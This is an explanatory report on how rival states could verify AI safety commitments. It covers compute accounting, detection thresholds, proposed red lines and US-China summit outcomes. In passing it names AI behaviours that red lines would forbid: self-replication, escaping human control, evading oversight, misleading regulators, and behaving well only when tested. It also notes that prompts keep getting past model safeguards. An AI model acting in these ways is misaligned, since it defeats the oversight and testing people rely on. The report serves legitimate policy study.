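# Verifying Rivals' AI Safety Measures and Shared Red Lines Between States

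## What verification means and why rival states ask for it

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments have done this for decades with missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants. Since about 2023, researchers have produced a small body of work on whether governments could do the same with artificial intelligence, for example whether the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a promise about how it trains or uses its most powerful AI models. The promises at issue are red lines, meaning AI uses, behaviours, capabilities or development activities that the parties agree never to allow. Red lines are easier to state than to verify. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed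 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A foreign government, however, has no ready way to see whether the people in a command centre really decide anything.

### Models, chips and hashes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which companies train and run on very large numbers of specialised chips. A model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces good outputs. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, code or instructions to other software. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so inspection is difficult because an inspector with free access to the file could steal what the state most wants to protect.

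Engineers measure computing work, or compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition, and they measure computing speed in FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can limit the total work in a training run, in FLOP, or the size of the machine, in FLOP per second. The common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second. Real jobs get perhaps 40% of that, so 10,000 such chips running for 90 days do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts of power.

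Much AI research happens at a far smaller scale. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight chips fit in one server and can do that much work in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. Most verification proposals therefore focus on the largest projects, which are hard to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that the biggest models of 2025 took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

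Verification proposals often use cryptographic commitments, which are short codes, or hashes, that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A state can hand over the hash today and keep the file. If it later has to show inspectors the file under controlled conditions, they can recalculate the hash to check whether the contents have changed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre. A device hashes and timestamps all traffic going in and out, and the operator must be able to show later, on request, that its declared jobs match that traffic.

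### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

The United Nations disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the London centre VERTIC produced the standard handbook on verification, *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003). It defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying. Monitoring is the gathering of that information by satellites, cameras, meters and inspectors. The judgement is a separate act, made at the political level according to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*.

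Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Applied to AI, a treaty might require safety tests for every training run above some size. Power meters would record a data centre's consumption, and analysts might notice that the site used more electricity than its declared jobs required. Political leaders would then decide whether the gap was due to a violation, an accounting error or a badly calibrated meter, and would raise any suspected violation with the other side. Woolf calls the evaluation stage essentially political because the data nearly always leave some doubt, and somebody must decide how much is tolerable.

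Enforcement comes after verification and is often someone else's job. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with nuclear agreements and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also separate verification from enforcement in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that much of the later literature builds on. They note that some hardware would blur the distinction. For example, a chip that blocks unapproved work both demonstrates compliance and compels it.

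Confidence-building is a looser idea than verification. UNIDIR lists it with detection and deterrence as one of the three ways verification works, because checks let an honest state show that it is honest. But states can also build confidence without verifying anything. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. The channel may stop one side from misreading an accident, but it provides no evidence about whether either side has kept to a limit.

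The AI literature uses "verification" more broadly than the handbook does, which matters when comparing papers. Harack and colleagues include reporting and monitoring in the term. Scher applies it to anything that could make one party justifiably more confident in another's compliance, so the catalogue of 28 candidate mechanisms includes some that only make violations less likely and collect no information.

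In terms borrowed from computer security, the Prover is the party showing that it complies, and the Verifier is the party or body checking. Under a deal between the United States and China, each government would be both. Under a multilateral treaty, the Verifier could be an international agency. A government may also act as Prover for private companies on its territory, which it would have to bind through its own laws.

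States can learn some things about each other without the Prover's help, from satellite pictures or spying. This works well for objects nobody can hide but badly for computation, since a data centre training a forbidden model may look from above exactly like one serving a chatbot. Harack and colleagues conclude that one-sided observation has limited use here and that the Prover must take part. This creates what they call the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that demonstrates compliance may also expose secrets. If a Prover refuses to take part, Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat the refusal as a breach in itself, or as a sign of a deeper one, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

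### Why states will not hold back alone

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes how the United States could lose ground in what may be the most consequential technology of the century if American laboratories slow down because their safety methods cannot keep up, while Chinese laboratories carry on. China faces a similar problem. If Beijing restrains its developers but believes that American ones are secretly advancing, it has a strong reason to defect.

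A state that takes care with its own AI systems weakens its industry and loses ground to rivals, and often it still faces the same hazards from everyone else's systems. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, if its makers are careless, helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control. Harack and colleagues compare the state's position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected.

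Politicians' statements reflect this reasoning. After agreeing to the incident channel, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both countries backing away from stricter AI rules in 2023 and 2024 amid talk of falling behind. This evidence deserves some caution because, in the American case, some of the warnings that strict rules would hand the lead to China came from technology lobbyists, who would have found the argument convenient whether or not it was true.

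Rivalry and mistrust get in the way of even modest arrangements, as Lim and Kok (2026) found in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* when the two governments were discussing the incident channel. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification central to a far more demanding deal, their draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, because the parties would not trust each other. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, expect that verification could help the two countries agree on more, though they add that some methods are more mature than others.

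How good does the checking have to be? A small calculation gives a feel for it; the numbers are illustrative. Give a state that keeps the agreement a payoff of 0. If it cheats and nobody finds out in time, it gains G. If the other side finds out in time to respond, the cheater loses L, through sanctions or a rival's resumed programme. Call the chance of timely detection p. The expected payoff from cheating is then

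(1 − p) × G − p × L

and restraint pays when that figure is below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 5 the threshold is 10/15, or two thirds.

Verification therefore need not be perfect to deter, as UNIDIR also says. The formula also shows how far detection and punishment can substitute for each other. If the punishment, L, rises to 20, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. As L approaches zero, the required chance of detection approaches 100%. UNIDIR warns that a verification system can do little to deter a state that does not mind the consequences of being caught.

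The traditional American test of whether detection comes "in time," in Woolf's account, is whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. A training run takes months, and once it ends the weights can be stored on a few drives in a safe, so proof that arrives a year later belongs under G. Deterrence depends on the cheating government's own estimate of p, which may be too high or too low.

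The model's largest omission is the danger that cheating poses to the cheater. Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the development of their successors. If successful cheating brings an expected harm of 6 to the cheater, the prize drops from 10 to 4 and the threshold from two thirds to four ninths. By that logic, a red line against loss of control should need less policing than a cap on military advantage. But this holds only for a government that believes in the danger. A government confident in its own engineers will put the harm near zero and still expect the full prize.

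False alarms, by contrast, make cheating harder to deter. If an honest state has a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly accused and losing the same L, the expected value of restraint falls below 0. With the original numbers, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.67 to 0.70. The calculation also assumes that the rival is complying. A state that thinks its rival is probably cheating already expects to lose by restraining itself, and a high chance that its own violations would be caught does not reduce that loss.

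### The four things a Verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues start with confidential declarations, in which organisations that own or use large amounts of compute would report which clusters they have and what they ran on them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The Verifier checks whether the declarations are accurate and complete, and whether the declared work obeys the rules. The scheme counts chips because electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

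The task divides into four claims. The percentages below are invented, for use in a moment.

| What the Verifier must establish | How a Prover could cheat | Illustrative chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work was done as claimed | Report a harmless training run in place of the real one | 95% |
| The declared models, data and code pass the agreed tests | Declare everything honestly and hope nobody spots a missing approval or banned biological data | 90% |
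| Known data centres do nothing undeclared | Run a secret job on declared chips | 90% |
| No large hidden stock of chips exists | Build a secret site, or scatter chips over many small ones | 30% |

If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. If the Prover declared a large job, the description is accurate and the work passed. An undeclared job would have needed either known chips or hidden ones, and the last two claims rule out both. The claims also depend on each other. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities shows little if the Prover submitted a different model from the one it runs. Narrower promises need less verification. A state that only wants to show that it trained one model in a particular way can leave out the search for hidden chips.

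A Prover that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it, and will look for the one least likely to be detected. The regime in the table therefore has a detection rate of about 30%, although its four figures average 76%. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so the Prover stands to gain by cheating. Raising the last figure from 30% to 70% would bring the regime above the threshold, while raising the first from 95% to 99% would leave its detection rate unchanged. This is why evidence that bears on all four claims at once, such as a whistleblower's report, is valuable.

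Baker and colleagues call this an approximation and name two exceptions. The route that is easiest to hide may be costly, so a Prover unwilling to build a secret data centre may accept a higher risk of discovery elsewhere. Small violations can also add up. If an agreement covers any use of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a Prover could divert 6,000 inside its declared data centres and hide another 6,000 elsewhere, staying under the limit in each place but exceeding it in total. They propose a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the agreed figure, so that 5,000 chips in either place would count as a violation.

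The buffer makes hidden chips harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well different controls work as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, and concluded that detection of hidden capacity fails first. Satellites reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. A Verifier who halves the limit to 5,000 therefore has to look for sites smaller than those satellites reliably find.

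## Red lines that have been proposed and the few that states have accepted

Verification requires agreed rules, and few exist for AI. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and AI company staff have proposed many red lines. The United States and China have both publicly accepted one, on nuclear weapons. According to the United States, the two countries accepted a second, on military AI more broadly, in November 2026.

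### Four kinds of red line

A red line can forbid a use of AI, a behaviour, a capability or a development activity. A use is something people do with a system. A rule that AI must never launch nuclear weapons, for example, binds the officers who decide whether to connect the software, even if the software could send the order. A behaviour is something the model does itself, such as copying itself onto another computer without permission. A capability is something the model could do if a user wanted it to, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Development activities take place in the laboratory, often before there is a finished model to test. For example, a red line could forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, if it runs faster than an agreed pace.

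The same danger can fall under all four kinds of red line. A government worried about biological weapons could punish people who ask AI for help with a pathogen, or require developers to make their models refuse. It could go further and forbid any model that contains the dangerous knowledge, since a thief who copies the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Or it could ban the training data. A Verifier needs different evidence for each rule. Catching misuse requires monitoring people, usually after the fact, while a tester can see whether a model refuses as soon as they ask it the question. Testers have to try hard to draw out a hidden capability, and inspectors have to examine the laboratory's files to check a ban on training data.

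Many lists of red lines have only two headings. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, separates uses from behaviours and shows that concern about surveillance can lead to both kinds of red line. A city may not use AI for mass surveillance, and an AI agent must refuse to track its owner's neighbours even when the owner tells it to. The explainer calls for developers to prove compliance with behavioural red lines before release, because fines and prison sentences cannot deter an irreversible loss of control.

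### What scientists, campaigners and AI workers have asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced an early and influential list of red lines. Their Beijing statement of March 2024, whose signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, contains five. No AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". None should unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four. This line matters especially to a Verifier, because a test result is weak evidence if the model can recognise the test and behave well for it.

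The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. In Venice in September 2024, the group called for research into ways for states to check safety claims, including those made by other states. These statements by scientists are not binding, but they show that prominent researchers from both countries could agree on specific prohibitions.

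Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its signatories ask governments for an international agreement, by the end of 2026, on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations have signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate; and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

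The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, which may help explain its broad support. Its organisers instead give ten examples. Six concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The organisers class the other four as behaviours, although some would fit better as capabilities. One of these four, the "termination principle", would prohibit building systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. For oversight, the organisers suggest a treaty, national licensing and audits, and an international technical body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

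In the half-year after the launch the organisers ran six workshops in five countries, attended by officials, company researchers and campaigners. They report that the same six areas emerged at every one:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN)
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

That is the organisers' reading of their own events, and it leaves out some disagreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at one of the six events, the Athens Roundtable in London, named seven areas. One of these, human rights and justice, has no counterpart among the organisers' six areas. The omission matters because that area contains eight of the European Union's existing bans, on practices such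 as scraping facial images and identifying people by their faces in real time. Agreement on a heading such as "offensive cyber capabilities" also leaves open which capabilities a state would have to give up.

The organisers described two ways to meet the deadline. The General Assembly could take up a resolution welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments could issue a joint statement starting treaty talks. Neither seems to have happened by early December 2026. Even if one did in the remaining weeks, it would only start negotiations, and the call was for a finished agreement.

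More than 1,100 staff at AI companies made a narrower request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request concerns a development activity and is a step short of a red line, because governments would first get the tools and then have to agree when to use them.

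A speed limit would also need a measure of speed. Governments could measure the compute that laboratories use for research, the share of the work that AI systems do, or the improvement in each new model, but a developer could get around any of these. A limit that inspectors enforced only in large data centres would miss the small-scale research that Scher describes.

### What governments have accepted

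Four summit results come closest to shared red lines between governments.

| Summit | Parties | Terms | Form | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Identify risk thresholds that frontier AI must not cross without effective mitigation | Ministerial statement, not binding | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | United States, China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' political statement | None |
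| Washington, September 2026 | United States, China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | None, and no limit on AI to verify |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States, China | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary's spoken account | None |

The Seoul ministers promised to look for red lines but did not set any, and China did not sign their statement, though the United States did. Twenty companies pledged in parallel to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under that wording, each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether its mitigation is adequate, so outsiders have no common standard to check against.

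At Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping accepted a more definite commitment. The words in the table come from the White House account of their meeting, and the official Chinese summary made the same point. The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each side remains free to let AI interpret radar warnings, rank targets or advise the person who decides. The text does not support the organisers' claim on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* site that the two countries have already accepted a wider ban, which would also cover "critical command-and-control decisions".

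Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system, and neither is likely to allow inspections. Both may still keep the promise, because a government that let software decide on a nuclear launch would risk its own survival.

The arrangement between the United States and China in September 2026 was about communication. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. Officials had already held a first round that month during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super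 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, though ABC News describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details.

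The governments have published little about how the incident channel will operate. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said shortly before Shenzhen that the governments would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

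*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary close to the Chinese side, gives a fuller agenda. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed people involved in the talks for the piece. It calls for the November round to settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and the consequences of not reporting. Such rules would make reporting mandatory rather than voluntary, but they would also create a new verification problem, because each government would need some way to learn of incidents that the other had concealed.

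By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it, nor do Bessent's remarks that news agencies reported afterwards.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent described the result on American television the next day. AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of the understanding, using "SI" for super intelligence. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These would be quite different rules, since the first would stop a drone from choosing a single target by itself, while the third would allow it if a person had ordered the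 operation.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents human control as Xi's proposal and does not indicate that Trump accepted it. It also does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

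Beijing may well accept what Bessent described. But until it says so publicly, the United States would find it hard to accuse China of a breach, and China could reasonably ask which of Bessent's three versions applied. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish an agreed text.

Compliance with a better text would still be hard to verify. A command system can log that an officer approved a strike, but a state could forge the log, and inspectors could not tell from a genuine one whether the officer weighed the decision or approved two hundred recommendations in an hour. The parties could make the rule somewhat easier to check by specifying what the human must do, such as approving each target separately, but inspectors would then need military records that states guard closely.

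### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The US government is willing to discuss particular dangers with China but opposes common rules. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

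China prefers a wider forum. In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should have the central role in AI governance and that China would also keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In November, when a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Each government's principles match its interests fairly well. Common limits would hurt the United States most because it leads in AI, while China, which faces export controls, has the most to gain from a forum whose membership its rival cannot set.

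So far the United Nations has mainly provided a place to negotiate. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states. Both cover only non-military AI, which excludes the nuclear line and the Shenzhen understanding. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* hoped that the panel would advise on which lines are clear enough to verify, and that the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a document defining some. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted, calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding.

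### The rules that middle powers already have

Countries without a frontier developer have to govern models that foreign companies build. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, as of 30 July 2026. They were looking for material for an international agreement on red lines and concluded that national practice mostly could not supply it.

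The researchers found 127 prohibitions in binding laws, draft bills and non-binding guidance. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome regardless of how it comes about. About half of the use prohibitions are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability, though the researchers excluded defence and national security rules, which may contain others. Loss of control is addressed in four different ways, with no common threshold. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously, New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and shutdown switches, India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out a process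 for deciding not to proceed.

Schwab and colleagues contrast this with the international debate, which they see as focused on capabilities. The contrast is only partial, because most of the Global Call's own ten examples are uses. Washington and Beijing may be a more telling comparison, since their one confirmed red line and one reported red line also concern uses. A promise about use leaves a state free to build whatever it likes. National legislators had another reason to begin with uses, because criminal law and online safety rules already gave them a way to punish conduct.

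This preference makes verification harder, because a regulator can test a model for a dangerous capability before its release but can act on a forbidden use only after somebody has attempted it. Detection is also the weakest part of the existing rules. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the remaining 56 or so, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans, the form closest to a red line, do worse than average, since 27 of 39 have no detection mechanism.

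One of the study's authors works for The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call. The findings are awkward for the campaign, so the connection gives little reason to doubt them. Some of these rules can be enforced. The European Union, for example, can fine companies that break its bans. But a domestic regulator checks companies for its own government, and the rules give rival states no right to inspect them.

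### The case against red lines

Trump objects that common rules would slow innovation. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reply that red lines are the minimum on which even rival governments can agree, and would not hinder safe innovation. Which side is right depends on the red line. Keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions would barely affect the industry, but a limit on automated AI research could greatly slow the leading laboratories. A government that expects to win the AI race will weigh that heavily.

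Other critics accept the aim but doubt that states can reach it. Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people deploy models. Schwab and colleagues also cite researchers at Chatham House, a London institute, who expect meaningful coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, because private companies hold the data on what models can do and existing institutions lack enforcement powers.

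The campaign responds that governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and that a coalition of smaller states produced the 1997 ban on landmines without the largest military powers. The Cold War treaties show that hostile states can agree on prohibitions. They are less encouraging about verification, since the Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspection system. The landmine ban is a poor precedent for frontier AI. A country that gives up mines removes them from its own territory whatever the great powers do, but a treaty on frontier models without the United States or China would leave out almost all of the developers it was meant to restrain. Schwab and colleagues see a more modest role for middle powers, which could build the systems to support an agreement, such as testing bodies and incident reporting, before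 the great powers are ready to join.

Red lines face a technical objection even if every government is willing to adopt them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* supports red lines but concedes that developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay within one. Nobody can fully trace why a model produces a given output, and people keep finding prompts that get past its safeguards. The paper would require such proof anyway. Regulators demand extremely low failure rates from nuclear plants whether or not the operator yet knows how to achieve them, and the paper argues that an AI developer who cannot meet the standard should redesign the system.

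That answer works better inside one country than between two rivals. A national regulator can refuse a licence until the developer meets the standard. Between the United States and China, a standard that no developer could meet would amount to a ban on frontier models, and each government would suspect the other of quietly excusing its own companies. Rivals are more likely to accept a line that a developer can demonstrably keep. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that defines the capability level at which it takes effect.

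## Turning a red line into a rule that can be checked

A prohibition that sets no threshold gives inspectors nothing to measure. If two governments promise never to release AI that "substantially" helps a weapons maker, each can decide for itself what "substantially" means. Shih and colleagues describe the task as turning governance goals into concrete claims that evidence could show to be true or false. Negotiators have to name the harm, choose a measurable proxy for it, set a threshold, list what each party must declare, and define a violation.

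The most troublesome choice is which measurable property should stand in for the red line. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could eventually check any rule on large-scale AI that the parties can express as measurable properties of models, data and code. But an inspector might prove that a model stayed under a limit on training operations or test scores without anybody knowing whether that limit keeps the public safe. Baker and colleagues leave that question to a separate analysis, which they call an unsolved problem.

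### A line on biological weapons

One possible red line is "no widely deployed model that substantially helps make biological weapons". The harm to be prevented is a deliberate outbreak, and negotiators would have to specify how large. They could borrow the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). They would also have to specify whose abilities the model must not substantially improve, since a model that greatly helps an amateur may add little to a state laboratory.

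The parties can't wait for attacks and count them, so they need a substitute measure. A written test of biological knowledge is the cheapest. Jackson and colleagues object that such tests can show whether a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or with what result. A ban on certain training data would be easy to state but hard to check completely. The methods that Baker and colleagues study might verify a rule that covers 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule that covers all of it, because training on the last few files takes very little compute.

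A trial with volunteers measures something closer to the harm. One group attempts harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and another without it. The difference in their performance is the "uplift". Companies often promise in their safety policies to prevent "meaningful uplift", but they don't specify how much uplift is meaningful. Jackson and colleagues expect that such trials may become the only way to estimate uplift, because as AI spreads into ordinary work there will be few records of what people can do without it.

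Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of the unaided group finish the tasks, and the parties agree that a model crosses the line if it raises the rate to 20%. With 50 people in each group, the measured difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a model that doubles the success rate could appear to have no effect. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to about 7 points. A usable rule would therefore set the size of the trial and state whether an inconclusive result counts as crossing the line.

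Doubling a model's success at laboratory tasks does not necessarily double the danger. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that estimates harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. Two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, would mean 20 expected deaths a year. An AI model that doubled the chance of success would add another 20. Governments could decide how much added harm they would tolerate and use that to set a pass mark. The inputs would be rough, though, and may be correlated. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and most current risk models assume that no pair is correlated.

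"Widely deployed" also needs a definition. The parties could count customers, but Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products would miss private uses, such as a large disinformation operation. Counting the chips that run the model would include those uses. A model that anyone can download needs separate treatment, because its users run it on their own machines. Each party would then declare the models above the agreed size, the chips that run them and the test results. Baker and colleagues propose that developers also declare the weights, data and code, using technology that lets a Verifier test them without taking a copy.

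The finished rule might read: "No party shall allow a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to run on more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, or permit the release of its weights, until it has passed the agreed trial." An inspector can then check whether every such model running at that scale has a hash on the list of models that passed. Developers update their models often, and every update changes the hash, so the parties would have to agree on how big an update must be to require a new trial.

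Running an untested model at that scale or swapping in a different model after the trial would be a violation. If a model passed honestly and later proved dangerous, its developer would have broken no rule, but the agreement could require a halt and a retest. On the question of whom to blame when a company breaks the rule, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report violations on their territory. A government would probably notice a violation before an international body does, so failing to report it would suggest complicity.

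### A line on military decisions

The same steps give a much weaker result for "no major military action by AI alone", a version of what Bessent described after Shenzhen. The harm to prevent is a war that software starts or widens before a person can stop it. The parties could define a major action as any strike on another state's territory. For "alone", they could require a named officer to review each target for at least 60 seconds before approving it. An officer who approved 200 recommendations in an hour would be in breach, having spent an average of at most 18 seconds on each.

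That is precise, but a foreign government could observe almost none of it. A missile fired on an officer's order looks the same on radar as one fired by software, and the military would guard its records of review times. Counting chips would not help much either. Baker and colleagues suggest a treaty might restrict the use of weapons data in frontier models, but concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

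States could declare which weapons need a person to close a physical switch, and demonstrate the switch on a sample. The demonstration would show only how that sample worked on that day. Evidence such as command software brought out by a defector could refute the wider claim that all the declared weapons always need a person, but evidence could hardly confirm it. States could partly solve this by adding a duty that others can observe. They might agree to hand over the approval records within 30 days of any strike that kills the other side's personnel, and to treat a refusal as a breach, although the records could still be false.

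Even without inspections, states could use talks to agree on what the terms of a red line mean. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons.

### Counting computation

Compute is the easiest stand-in to state exactly. The total for a training run is

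FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

where the operations per second are one chip's peak speed and utilisation is the share of that peak the job really achieves. A thousand H100s running for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, at 40% utilisation do

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Utilisation is harder to see, and a developer who reports 20% when the truth is 40% halves the declared total. The inspector can instead assume 100%, which gives a ceiling of 2.6 × 10^24 operations in the example. If that ceiling is below the limit, the total is within the limit at any utilisation. The rule must also specify the number format, because chips do more operations per second with less precise numbers.

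Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in four proposals. The strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column applies the formula to H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

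| Proposal | Training banned above | Lower level | Limits on computing speed | H100s needed to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 3,200 |
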